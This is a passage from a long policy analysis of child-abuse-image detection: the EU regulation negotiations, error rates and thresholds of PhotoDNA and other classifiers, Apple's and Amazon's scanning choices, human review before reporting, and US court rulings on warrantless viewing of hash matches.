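Article 10 contains the safeguards, which the Presidency meant to mirror those of the temporary exception as closely as possible. Detection technology must be effective and the least intrusive available, and it must "limit to the maximum extent possible the rate of errors". It may not extract more from a message than the search strictly needs. The service must assess the effect on data protection in advance, provide regular human oversight, and have a person step in where necessary, particularly when it identifies a potential error. It must also run a complaints system that users can easily find and "rectify without delay" the consequences of mistaken detection, a duty the American reporting statute does not impose.

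Neither the article nor the rest of the May text sets a numerical error rate, though services must publish the numbers and ratios of their false positives each year. The Commission's 2022 proposal used the same wording about the maximum extent possible, also without a number.

Taken literally, the formula is impossible to apply. A service can eliminate false positives by setting the threshold so high that the system never flags anything. The effectiveness requirement rules that out, but the text doesn't specify how many missed cases are acceptable to avoid one false flag. A company could defend a classifier that wrongly flags one lawful item in a thousand by arguing that no better one exists, and a regulator would have no numerical limit to cite in response.

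There are decent reasons not to write an accuracy threshold into the law. A legal limit could soon become too lax as detection improves, or become a target that companies tune their tests to meet. A required precision would also mean different things on different services because the base rate varies so much, though a maximum false positive rate measured on real traffic would avoid that problem. Wilde proposes instead that the law separate matching known images from detecting new material, and that nobody deploy the latter without a credible plan for validating it. That seems more workable, since it would produce the measurement missing from the dispute. The May text goes part of the way with an independent public audit at the service's expense, but the Presidency left that clause in brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed.

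Under Article 10, the service must also tell a flagged user about the flag "without undue delay", but only after Europol or the national police have confirmed that this would not interfere with an investigation. The text sets no deadline for this confirmation. For orders to remove content, by contrast, the negotiators provisionally set the period of secrecy at nine weeks. A parent whose bath photo was mistakenly reported could wait far longer to learn of the report, and cannot complain about it until then.

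### Whether voluntary scanning would stay voluntary

Critics of the Council's position say its risk duties would make voluntary scanning compulsory in practice. They argue that Article 4, which requires services to reduce the risk of abuse, creates a strong incentive to scan even if scanning is called voluntary, according to the technology news site Notebookcheck. The May text gives this argument some support because it would add scanning on a service's own initiative to the risk-reduction measures listed in Article 4(1). The Council's text of late 2025 also contained a review clause that would allow compulsory orders to be considered later, according to another leaked German memo, *LEWP Meeting 12 November 2025* (2025).

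Critics usually understate the evidence that the regulation would not pressure services to detect abuse material. Denmark agreed to state in the preamble that nothing in the regulation imposes a duty to detect, according to Agence Europe's *Online child sexual abuse material Danish Presidency of EU Council intends to*. A Council of the EU (2026) note from June proposed dropping two provisions that would have given some force to any pressure to detect. National authorities would no longer have to evaluate the risk that remained after a service had taken its measures, and the risk categories would be removed because they had existed to support general detection orders. The Presidency was still consulting governments on whether the listed measures would be mandatory.

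The claim misstates the law as drafted, but it may still correctly predict how companies will behave. A lawyer who has to show an authority that a service took its risks seriously will favor scanning because it is easy to document. This could increase false positives, because a company that scans to satisfy a regulator has to prove that it scans but has less reason to care whether it scans accurately.

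Several governments, by contrast, object to leaving scanning voluntary. Hungary called voluntary scanning insufficient on its own. Agence Europe quoted one diplomat in *Online child abuse content Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light* as saying that the Danish draft "removes most of the added value" of the Commission's proposal. The Commission's representative argued in November 2026 that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale across the EU, which is the best argument for a permanent exception. Spain's representative said that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That is alarming, but it adds little to the case for scanning private messages, because companies may already search public videos.

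Child-protection groups want a secure legal basis for detection more than they want detection to be mandatory. When the exception was about to lapse, 247 organizations condemned the "irresponsible gap in child protection", and a coalition of child rights advocates has called for a permanent legal basis that includes grooming. The IWF argues that matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy, but this argument does not cover new images or grooming.

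### Where the talks stood on 6 December 2026

A sixth round of high-level talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission ended in late September without agreement on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026), Breyer celebrated the failure of what he called a "dirty deal". He is a former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament and, like EDRi and the IWF, has taken a side in the dispute. Much of the rest of the record comes from leaks published by the German outlet netzpolitik.org, whose writers openly oppose the plan.

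One of these leaks, a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, sets out the positions. At least nine countries wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would accept known images only. France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line. Parliament's negotiators insisted on limiting searches to specific users and known material, with a judge's approval, which is narrower than Parliament's 2023 position. Ireland, which took over the Presidency in July, considered bypassing the negotiators and taking the matter to the leaders of Parliament's political groups, but denied having contacted those leaders.

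In the spring, negotiators provisionally agreed a clause that the regulation may not "weaken, circumvent or otherwise undermine" encryption, and the Presidency read it as excluding encrypted content from both orders and voluntary searches. On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked Irish proposal. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports the German Bar Association's warning that the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association, which opposes scanning without suspicion, says this could allow companies to choose client-side scanning. Whether and how far it did would depend on whether the general clause survived and how courts read it.

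Client-side scanning would add a new source of false positives. If the matching software sits on every phone, people can take it apart and try to make harmless pictures that match the list, which they could then send to someone they want to get into trouble. In an open letter, scientists warn about such deliberately triggered matches. The letter had 594 signatures on 1 December (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026) and more than 650 a day later (Alvy, *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, 2026). The signatories support Parliament's demand to limit scanning to suspects identified by a judicial authority.

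The letter also argues that an error rate of a few percent would expose millions of people's data, and that perceptual hashing is "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". Scanning for known images cannot have an error rate that high today, because even if every one of Microsoft's flags in 2024 had been wrong, the company would have wrongly flagged fewer than three items in a million. A classifier that looks for signs of grooming in conversations could conceivably have an error rate of a few percent. The warning about deliberate attacks is harder to dismiss, because a good record with ordinary users' pictures is little evidence of how the system would handle pictures designed to deceive it.

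The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the last round of negotiations. According to Reuter, the options included a package that would both prolong voluntary scanning and allow broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous because the choice had been between mass surveillance and targeted measures, and the package would bring both. By 6 December there was no deal on private messages, and the negotiators were due to meet on 8 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary exception will continue until April 2028, and the companies will keep choosing their own thresholds.

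## Setting the threshold for a flag

A simple rule from decision theory predicts how a company that looks only at its own costs will choose its threshold.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a photo has a probability *p* of being a real violation. The company can act on it, by flagging or reporting it, or leave it alone. Let C_FP be what a false positive costs the company and C_FN what a false negative costs it. Acting then costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average and leaving the photo alone costs *p* × C_FN, so acting is the cheaper choice when

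*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The earlier comparison of a fine with the cost of a mistaken report was one case of this rule, with C_FN equal to the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The table applies the rule to invented costs. Only their ratio matters, so the unit could be a dollar or a thousand dollars.

| Situation | C_FP | C_FN | Cut-off | Lawful photos per violation at the cut-off |
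|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special law | 1 | 4 | 20% | 4 |
| A penalty for inaction | 1 | 19 | 5% | 19 |
| The penalty, plus immunity for mistakes | 0.2 | 19 | about 1% | 95 |

In the last row, the company acts on photos that are about twenty times less likely to be violations than those in the first row, although neither the software nor the photos have changed.

The company's calculation leaves out the harm to a wrongly accused user, even one who spends a night in a cell, unless he can sue. It also leaves out the harm to the child in an abuse image that the company misses, except through fines, lawsuits and bad press. These omissions can cancel out. Suppose a mistaken report does 100 units of harm to the user and a missed case does 1,900 to the child. Adding these to the company's own costs of 1 and 19 gives a cut-off of 101 / 2,020, or 5%, the same as the company would choose from its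 own costs alone. A law that reduces only one of the company's costs upsets this balance. Immunity lowers the company's cut-off to about 1%, and on these figures, reporting a photo with a 1% to 5% chance of being real does more harm than good on average.

### Flagging and reporting are separate decisions

The rule treats flagging and reporting as a single act, but the distinction matters under American law, which punishes only a knowing failure to report. The detection threshold is the score above which the software flags an item. The reporting threshold is how likely a violation must be, given the flag and anything else the company has learned, before the company reports it.

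The fine for failing to report tends to lower the threshold for reporting a photo that the software has already flagged. Staying silent about that photo might count as a knowing failure to report, so the fine is part of C_FN, the cost of a false negative. The fine doesn't apply to a photo the company never learned about, so missing one can hurt the company only in other ways, such as through a lawsuit or damage to its reputation.

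Let *p* be the probability that an item is real, *m* the company's loss from missing a real one, and *h* the average cost of handling a flag, including staff time, storage and legal risk. Flagging is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *h* / *m*. If *h* is 1 and *m* is 4, the software should flag anything with more than a 25% chance of being real. If *m* is less than *h*, no probability is high enough, and the cheapest policy is not to search at all. The fine raises *h*, because each flag gives the company something it could be punished for mishandling. The fine can therefore lower the threshold for reporting a flagged item while raising the threshold for flagging it.

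Some companies search anyway, so *m* is not zero for everyone. Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, told Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that companies adopted it to enforce their own terms of service. Farid is a harsh critic of the industry and thinks it delayed for years for a reason that no statute mentions. In his testimony to Congress, Farid (2019), in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, argued that companies feared they would have no excuse for ignoring other kinds of abuse once they had shown they could remove this kind.

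A company can keep its detection threshold loose and its reporting threshold strict if someone reviews flags before reporting them. The European Commission describes this arrangement, in which a service tunes its tool to miss as little as possible and relies on human review to filter out the extra false positives. But Farid told Fairbrother that some companies trusted PhotoDNA enough to send its matches to NCMEC without looking at them. For those companies the two thresholds are the same, and the accuracy of their reports depends entirely on the tool and its settings.

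### Where "1 in 50 billion" comes from

The European Commission says its figure for PhotoDNA rests on testing, but it cites 2019 testimony in which Farid called the number an "expected error rate" and described no test. The number also predates the tool's deployment. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, trace it to a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008. The list required any detection technology to misclassify no more than one image in 50 billion, recognize at least 99% of abuse images and take under two milliseconds per image.

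ICMEC, the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, gives a figure of 1 in 10 billion for the same tool. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, cites a claim by NCMEC of less than 1 in a trillion, and suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions. The two figures differ by at least a factor of 100, which would be surprising if they came from the same careful test.

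PhotoDNA cannot have a single error rate because its errors depend on how closely two fingerprints must agree. According to Steinebach's reconstruction, the software turns a picture gray, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it records how strongly the brightness changes in four directions, which gives a fingerprint of 144 numbers between 0 and 255. Two pictures match if the distance between their fingerprints (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) is below a chosen limit. Raising this limit makes matching looser, unlike raising the threshold on a classifier's score, which makes flagging stricter. Microsoft has not published the limit it uses.

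Steinebach, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology in Germany, tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses. He altered the photos, counted how many of the altered copies the software still recognized, and compared the originals with one another to look for false matches.

| Distance limit | Copies found after heavy compression | Copies found after cropping 9 rows and columns of pixels | Copies found after cropping 19 | Photos falsely matched with another |
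|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.7% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 0.6% |

The photos were 400 pixels on their longer side, so someone could defeat the stricter settings by trimming a thin strip off the edge. A service that wants to catch cropped copies has to loosen the limit and accept more false matches. Steinebach recommends a limit between 150 and 175, but warns that a service checking billions of photos against a long list may need a stricter one.

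Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, at KU Leuven, ran a leaked copy of PhotoDNA on about 198,000 unaltered photos of celebrities' faces, comparing every picture with every other. At a limit of 150, they found one pair of different pictures that matched, and the software missed 24.1% of the pairs that looked the same to a person. At 175, they found 32 false pairs and 17.8% missed. They say the results hold for the version Microsoft currently uses. Steinebach had found no false match at a limit of 200. The most likely reason for the difference is that portraits resemble one another, with a face in the middle and a plain background, and little else remains after PhotoDNA shrinks a picture to 26 by 26 pixels.

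The paper's most alarming estimate is that 16.1% of images would be false positives at a limit of 175 in a set of 100 million. This is the share of images that would resemble at least one other image in the same set. A scanner compares users' photos only with the list, not with one another, so the length of the list matters more than the volume of traffic.

About 198,000 pictures make roughly 19.6 billion pairs, so one false pair is an error rate of about 1 in 20 billion comparisons, surprisingly close to the disputed figure. If the list held 300,000 images, the number Steinebach gives for the Internet Watch Foundation, about one innocent portrait in 65,000 would match something on it at a limit of 150, and about one in 2,000 at 175.

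Even the lower of these rates is too high to describe real traffic. Applied to the 9.6 billion items Microsoft scanned in 2024, it would produce about 147,000 false flags, more than five times the number of items Microsoft identified as abuse material that year. Either Microsoft uses a stricter threshold, or email attachments are much less alike than celebrity portraits. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that their pictures are a narrow sample and that real abuse material may produce fewer errors.

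The official figure of "1 in 50 billion" fails a similar check. If it means one error per comparison, a list of 300,000 images would give about 58,000 false flags in Microsoft's traffic, again more than its total flags. If it means one error per photo scanned, Microsoft should have had almost none in 2023 and 2024, but it reversed decisions on 34 items in those years. It is unclear from the testimony which is meant. It is best to treat the number as a 2008 design goal that people later quoted as a measured result.

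Hash matching can still be precise. According to the European Commission, Google's reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items its hash matching flagged under the EU exemption in 2023 and 10 of 1,834 in 2024. Its precision on real traffic was about 99.5% in 2024. But Google did not say how many items it had scanned, so nobody can calculate how often its matching flags a lawful photo.

Outsiders could settle much of this if they could test the tool on the material it is meant to find. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) left out PhotoDNA because it is a controlled technology and hard to obtain. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organizations that hold abuse material to let them test on it, but had received no positive reply when they submitted their paper.

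### Choosing a point on a classifier's curve

A classifier allows a wider range of trade-offs between false positives and missed violations than hash matching does. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real violations that the system catches, and usually lowers precision. The table shows a hypothetical classifier on 10 million items, of which 1,000 are violations.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Lawful items flagged | Recall | Precision |
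|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 100 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 1,000 | 80% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 10,000 | 95% | 9% |

The cost rule applies to the flags added at each step, so the average precision in the last column can mislead. Moving from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 300 violations and 900 lawful items, so a quarter of the new flags are correct. A company with a cut-off of 20% would take that step. Moving to 0.5 adds 150 violations and 9,000 lawful items, so only about 1.6% of the new flags are correct. A company with a cut-off of 20% or 5% would stay at 0.7, but one whose cut-off had fallen to 1% would move to 0.5 and flag ten times as many lawful items as at 0.7.

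A company should also not read a score as a probability. In the example, items that score between 0.5 and 0.7 are real violations 1.6% of the time. To apply the cost rule, the company has to check a sample of items at each score and count how many are violations. It has to repeat the check on every service it runs, because the share of violations at each score changes with the base rate.

Vendors and regulators often quote one of these numbers without the others. The European Commission, for example, cites 99% precision for Thorn's classifier but gives no recall. Almost any classifier can reach high precision if it flags only the most blatant cases. The Commission also cites research in which software detected grooming with 92% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are right, so a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the invented traffic above.

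Yubo's moderators took no action on 20% of the cases its software flagged as grooming in 2023, and on 13% in 2024. The app suspended 6,780 accounts in the EU for soliciting or sexually exploiting children in 2023, but identified only 3,742 cases of solicitation in 2024. A better model combined with fewer offenders would explain both changes, but so would a stricter threshold without any improvement in the software. Choosing between these explanations would require an estimate of recall.

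### Apple's thirty matches

In August 2021 Apple proposed a design that put an extra threshold on the whole account. Before a photo was uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, software on the user's device would compare it with an encrypted list of hashes. Apple's servers could read the results only after the account had passed a set number of matches, which Apple (2021) expected to be 30. Employees would then look at reduced copies of the matching photos before disabling or reporting the account.

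Apple tested its matching software, NeuralHash, on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and got three false matches. It got none on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. Apple then assumed a false match rate of one in a million. It called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains that Apple assumed a photo library larger than any user's and calculated how many matches to require to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. If false matches occur independently, the threshold is 30 for a library of between five and six million photos.

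Farid called Apple's threshold "preposterously high", and the arithmetic largely supports him. Suppose a billion innocent accounts held 20,000 photos each. At Apple's measured error rate, a threshold of one match would send about 600,000 of those accounts to a reviewer. A threshold of two would send about 180, and a threshold of three would probably send none. Farid suggested having a person review an account after one or two matches.

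The best argument for a higher threshold is that false matches may not be independent. Steinebach found that the closest different pictures in a set of 160,000 came from a single series, taken moments apart. A parent who takes ten nearly identical photos of one bath could therefore get ten false matches at once. This is a reason to require more than three matches, but it hardly justifies requiring thirty.

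The drawback of the design was that someone could store 29 known abuse images without Apple learning of any of them. Apple would probably not have been liable for failing to report those images under the American statute. Its servers could not decrypt or even count the matches in an account below the limit, so Apple could hardly have had actual knowledge of them. Apple said the encryption was for privacy, and there is no need to doubt that, but the design also suited a law that penalizes companies only for failing to report what they know about. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security.

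### Amazon's million reports

Amazon chose the opposite extreme when scanning its AI training data. According to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), it compared the data with a database of known abuse material involving real victims. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it deliberately used "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning".

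Amazon has since published the result. In 2025, it scanned billions of items from the public web, removed 1,098,047 that its software had flagged, and reported all of them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, about 250 for every confirmed item.

If "billions" means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged at most about one lawful item in 1,800. Nearly all its flags were still wrong, because so little of the scanned material was CSAM.

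By the cost rule, the threshold for removing images from the training data should be very low. Losing a million lawful pictures out of billions hardly affects a training set, while training on an abuse image harms the child again and could cause a scandal. Amazon's mistake was to use the same threshold for reporting. Reports that are right 0.4% of the time are worth filing only for a company that loses over 250 times as much from a missed report as from a mistaken one. That ratio is plausible because a company loses little by filing a mistaken report. Amazon said it wanted to avoid accidentally missing something, but the statute does not punish accidental misses.

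The loose threshold in Amazon's scanner created problems for NCMEC and misled newspapers and lawmakers. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash, so its staff had nothing to check. Pfefferkorn adds in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC learned of the false positives only about a week before the press did. Amazon had also ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on the reports. Its AI unit filed 30,759 reports in all of 2024 and 380,000 in the first half of 2025, and newspapers and a Senate press release mistook the increase for a surge in AI-generated abuse images, although none of the 380,000 reports concerned an AI-generated image.

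Publicity then gave Amazon a reason to avoid mistaken reports, which the statute had not done. After the Bloomberg story, Senator Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the company on 8 April 2026. In its reply two weeks later, Amazon (2026) said that it had retracted 1,093,671 reports, sent NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed images, and added filters that substantially reduced the false positive rate. There is no sign that it paid a fine.

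Amazon Photos, the company's storage service for customers, was subject to the same statute in the same year. It also matched hashes, but reviewers verified the matches. The service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts. A mistaken report from it would have falsely implicated a customer.

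## Deciding whether a person looks before the report is sent

American law lets companies decide whether a person checks flagged files before they are reported. In 2025 Amazon's photo service had employees check each match before reporting it, while Amazon's AI unit reported a million flags that nobody had checked. Yahoo's policy is to have a person open every file before the company reports it, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), a child pornography case. Google's reviewers open some flagged files, and its software reports others automatically. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Tolbert* (2024) describes an AOL system that filed reports without anyone at the company opening the emails.

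### What a look is worth

A reviewer's value depends on how often the software is wrong. The table uses error figures that three companies have published. Its last column assumes that the reviewer passes on 95% of real violations and mistakenly passes on 5% of lawful items.

| Source of the flags | Share of flags that were right | Items opened for each wrong flag | Share right after a fallible review |
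|---|---|---|---|
| Google, hash matching, 2024 | 99.5% | 183 | 99.97% |
| Yubo, grooming classifier, 2024 | 87% | 8 | 99% |
| Amazon, AI training data, 2025 | 0.4% | 1 | 7% |

Yubo's moderators find a mistake in one of every eight cases, so their work is clearly worthwhile. Google's reviewers open 183 files to find one mistake, and nearly all the other files show real abuse. The last row is pessimistic, since no reviewer would mistake 5% of ordinary web pictures for child abuse. But it shows that review cannot fully make up for a very loose threshold when many lawful items are hard to judge.

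Amazon could have discovered that its threshold was wrong by checking a random sample of 500 files, without opening a million. The sample would have contained about two real violations, and at half a minute per file, one person could have reviewed it in an afternoon. But sampling would not help a customer whose photo was outside the sample, so a service that reports named people has more reason to open every file.

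Money is probably not the main obstacle for a large company. Google filed 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026). If each contained ten files and a reviewer spent thirty seconds on each file, the work would take about 46,000 hours, or 23 full-time employees. The file count and review time are guesses, and videos take longer, but Google could afford several times as many reviewers. A small site with one moderator is in a different position. The more serious harm is to the reviewers, who spend their working days looking at the abuse of children, and to the children, whose pictures one more stranger sees. That harm is a good reason not to open another copy of a known image, but a weaker reason not to open a picture that only a classifier has flagged, because no person has judged it.

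Review also takes time, though often much less than the steps that follow. In the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Lowers* (2026), a user uploaded 156 files to Google Drive on 20 September 2019. Google's reviewers opened 31 of them, and the company reported all 156 three days after the upload. NCMEC sent the report to the wrong county in Virginia, where it sat for half a year. A detective in the right city applied for her first warrant more than eight months after the upload. Delay matters far more when a child is in immediate danger, but a company can review those cases first.

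Privacy is a reason to limit review, because a reviewer who opens a wrongly flagged file sees a picture that its owner never meant to share. But if the company skips the review, someone else often sees the file instead. In *State v. Gasper*, a Wisconsin ruling available on FindLaw, nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had opened the flagged video, and the first person to watch it worked for the state's Department of Justice. An innocent user would probably prefer that a company employee see the file, since the employee can drop the matter without telling anyone.

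### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant based on probable cause. The amendment does not restrict a private company acting on its own initiative, so prosecutors can use what the company finds. A company compelled to search could count as the government's agent, and no judge could issue a warrant to search everyone's mail. The reporting statute helps avoid this problem by stating that companies are not required to monitor their users. In 2026 Wisconsin's highest court unanimously held that Google had acted as a private party when it scanned a user's account, according to Courthouse News.

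NCMEC does not have the same freedom. In *United States v. Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016), AOL's software had matched one of four pictures attached to an email and sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four. The court held that NCMEC was a government entity or agent, partly because federal law gives it special duties and powers, and that the analyst had gone further than AOL, which had not read the email or examined the other three attachments. In *Lowers*, NCMEC's employee opened the same 31 files as Google's reviewers and left the other 125 closed. If a company doesn't look at a file, probably nobody will until it reaches the police.

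Requiring companies to open every flagged file before reporting it might reduce mistaken reports, but it could also put the evidence at risk of being excluded in court, because an employee who opens a customer's file when the law requires it looks much like a government agent.

### Whether police may open a file that nobody has viewed

Police don't need a warrant to repeat a private party's search. In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court let the agents look inside because there was a "virtual certainty" that they would learn nothing more of significance. In *Walter* (1980), people who had received a misdelivered parcel of films read the labels but did not watch the films, and the Court held that the FBI needed a warrant to project them. Judges have to decide which of these cases a hash match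 more closely resembles.

In *Reddick* (2018), which concerned Microsoft's matching system, the Fifth Circuit held that an officer who opens a matched file only confirms what the match has already revealed. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *Miller* (2020), reasoning that a Google employee had already viewed an identical picture and that the matching was almost perfectly accurate. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Wilson* (2021), reasoning that an officer who looks at a picture learns more than the match revealed, and that Google's inspection of someone else's copy does not reduce the user's privacy in their own file. The Second Circuit took the same view of an image from a Gmail account in *United States v. Maher* (2024). In 2026 the Fourth Circuit sided with the Ninth and Second, and the Eleventh Circuit sided with the Fifth and Sixth.

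| Federal appeals court | States | May police open an unviewed match without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, *Reddick* | Louisiana, Mississippi, Texas | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit, *Miller* | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio, Tennessee | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit, *Brillhart* | Alabama, Florida, Georgia | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, *Wilson* | California and eight other western states | No |
| Second Circuit, *Maher* | Connecticut, New York, Vermont | No |
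| Fourth Circuit, *Lowers* | Maryland, North Carolina, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia | No |

The disagreement is largely about how much a match proves. The Eleventh Circuit observed that a computer derives the hash from the same data it uses to display the image, and is less likely than a person to confuse two images. On this view, a match means an employee doesn't need to repeat a judgment that a colleague has already made. The argument is convincing for a cryptographic hash such as MD5, which the court believed Google had used.

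The Fourth Circuit pointed out that a perfect match to a mislabeled image produces a false positive. It cited *Holmes* (2024), in which Facebook reported a match with supposed abuse material. An FBI agent opened the two pictures without a warrant, and they did not meet the federal definition. In the Fourth Circuit case, the government offered no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers or software were. At the hearing, its lawyer gave the odds of a mistaken match as better than one in 9.2 quintillion, then conceded that no expert in the case had said so. Google stated in an affidavit that its system also finds "very similar" images.

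Courts have been careless with accuracy figures. The Eleventh Circuit's collection of them includes an error rate of "one in fifty billion", which another court had accepted in 2025. That figure is PhotoDNA's old design goal, and it should not be listed with the far smaller odds that two different files share a cryptographic hash.

*Johnson* dealt directly with approximate matching. Google's video tool flags a file if any part of it resembles a known video, even if someone has modified the video or mixed it with lawful footage. The tool sent nineteen reports covering about 220 files, none of which a Google employee had opened. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had let police rely on an inexact match, and it declined to do so itself. It assumed, without deciding, that the detective had needed a warrant.

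Judge Randolph wrote in a concurrence that Google had warned the user that it scanned for illegal material, so the user could not reasonably expect the files to stay private. He compared the software to a dog trained to smell drugs. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected the argument from Google's terms, reasoning that a hotel guest expects housekeeping to enter the room but not the police. If Randolph's view prevailed, police could open every reported file, whether or not an employee had looked at it.

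The U.S. Supreme Court could resolve the split. In January 2026, five of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's seven justices applied the private search rule to the Snapchat video, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The defendant petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in April, and the Court was to consider the petition on 28 September, according to its docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

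A warrant requirement offers less protection than it seems to for a user whose lawful photo matched by mistake. The judge in *Johnson* found that the detective's application showed probable cause, although it didn't describe what the videos showed. A judge who reads that a file matched a list of abuse images will usually approve the search without seeing the file, and an officer will then open it. Prosecutors don't necessarily lose their case if police skip the warrant. The courts in *Lowers* and *Johnson* both let them use the evidence, and Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reports the same outcome in *Maher*. When a company sends a report without viewing the file, it saves the cost of the review and leaves police with the extra work of applying for a warrant.

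### What police made of the reports

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that the CyberTipline leads to the rescue of children and the arrest of abusers, but that many people believe it falls short of its potential. They interviewed 66 people, including police officers, NCMEC staff and employees of online platforms, according to Newser's *AI-Generated Child Sex Abuse May Swamp Tip Line*.

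The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* mainly found that police cannot tell which reports to investigate first, partly because many platforms send low-quality reports and partly because the law limits when files can be opened. Two reports may each describe one user uploading one image, yet one leads nowhere and the other leads to a man who is abusing a child at home. Some reports are false alarms, and others concern memes, images that people share as jokes or in outrage. "It drives law enforcement nuts," said Grossman, one of the researchers. The researchers suggested that platforms label memes. A reviewer can often do this in seconds, but a hash match can do it only if someone has already labeled the original.

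Pfefferkorn (2024) reports in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that the system had already seen several key improvements by July 2024. The REPORT Act's longer preservation period, for example, makes evidence less likely to disappear before an officer reaches the report. But the legal problem has grown. When the study appeared, only the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine states, had ruled that police need a warrant to open an unviewed match. Federal appeals courts covering seventeen states now require one.

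### The dispute over Meta's tips

In early 2026, New Mexico put Meta on trial for endangering children on its platforms. State officials testified that many of Meta's tips were "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, replied on 19 March that federal law caused the volume of reports.

He had some support. Nine days earlier, the Fourth Circuit had written in a footnote to *Lowers* that the duty to report an "apparent" violation covers debatable material, including pictures that may turn out not to show abuse. The court did not need this point to decide the case, but a cautious lawyer will still take it into account. In *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen advised companies to read the duty broadly.

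The footnote gives Meta a reason to report a doubtful picture, but it does not explain why a company would report an obviously harmless one, which an employee could open and reject without breaking the law. "Trash" could also refer to several kinds of report. Human review would filter out lawful pictures and could label memes, but it would do little for a report of real abuse material that gives police no way to find the sender.

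The trial gave Meta little reason to report less. According to MLex, testimony described the company as sending an overwhelming number of tips while it let groomers reach children. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered Meta to pay $375 million, the maximum. The evidence included an estimate by Meta's employees that encrypting Messenger by default would affect its ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of abuse material. The testimony about useless tips was embarrassing, but the verdict punished Meta for failing to protect children, and the penalty was 375 times the highest federal fine for failing to report.

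### What a reviewer cannot see

A reviewer can catch a chance resemblance between two fingerprints, a lawful picture that someone put on the list by mistake, or a scanner with a badly chosen threshold. Other mistakes are as hard for a person to spot as for a machine. Suppose a parent photographs a rash on a toddler's groin because a doctor asked to see it. Under federal law, nudity alone does not make a picture illegal. The picture must be sexual, and whether it is may depend on why someone took it, but the reviewer can't see the doctor's request. A reviewer also often can't tell from a picture whether someone is seventeen or nineteen.

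Confirming what a picture shows does not identify the offender either, as the German cases of hijacked accounts showed. In *Lowers*, the internet address led police to a house in Virginia where a couple lived with children aged 8 and 13. Officers seized ten devices and found nothing. The suspect was the couple's adult son, who had moved out. Google's reviewers had opened 31 of the files and judged them correctly, but this did not prevent the search of his parents' home.

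Reviewers also follow instructions that the company writes under the same incentives that shape its software's threshold. If the lawyers conclude that a missed report costs a hundred times as much as a mistaken one, they will tell reviewers to report whenever in doubt, and most family photos that raise any doubt will go to NCMEC. Human review then removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the plausible ones, which are the most dangerous for the person accused.

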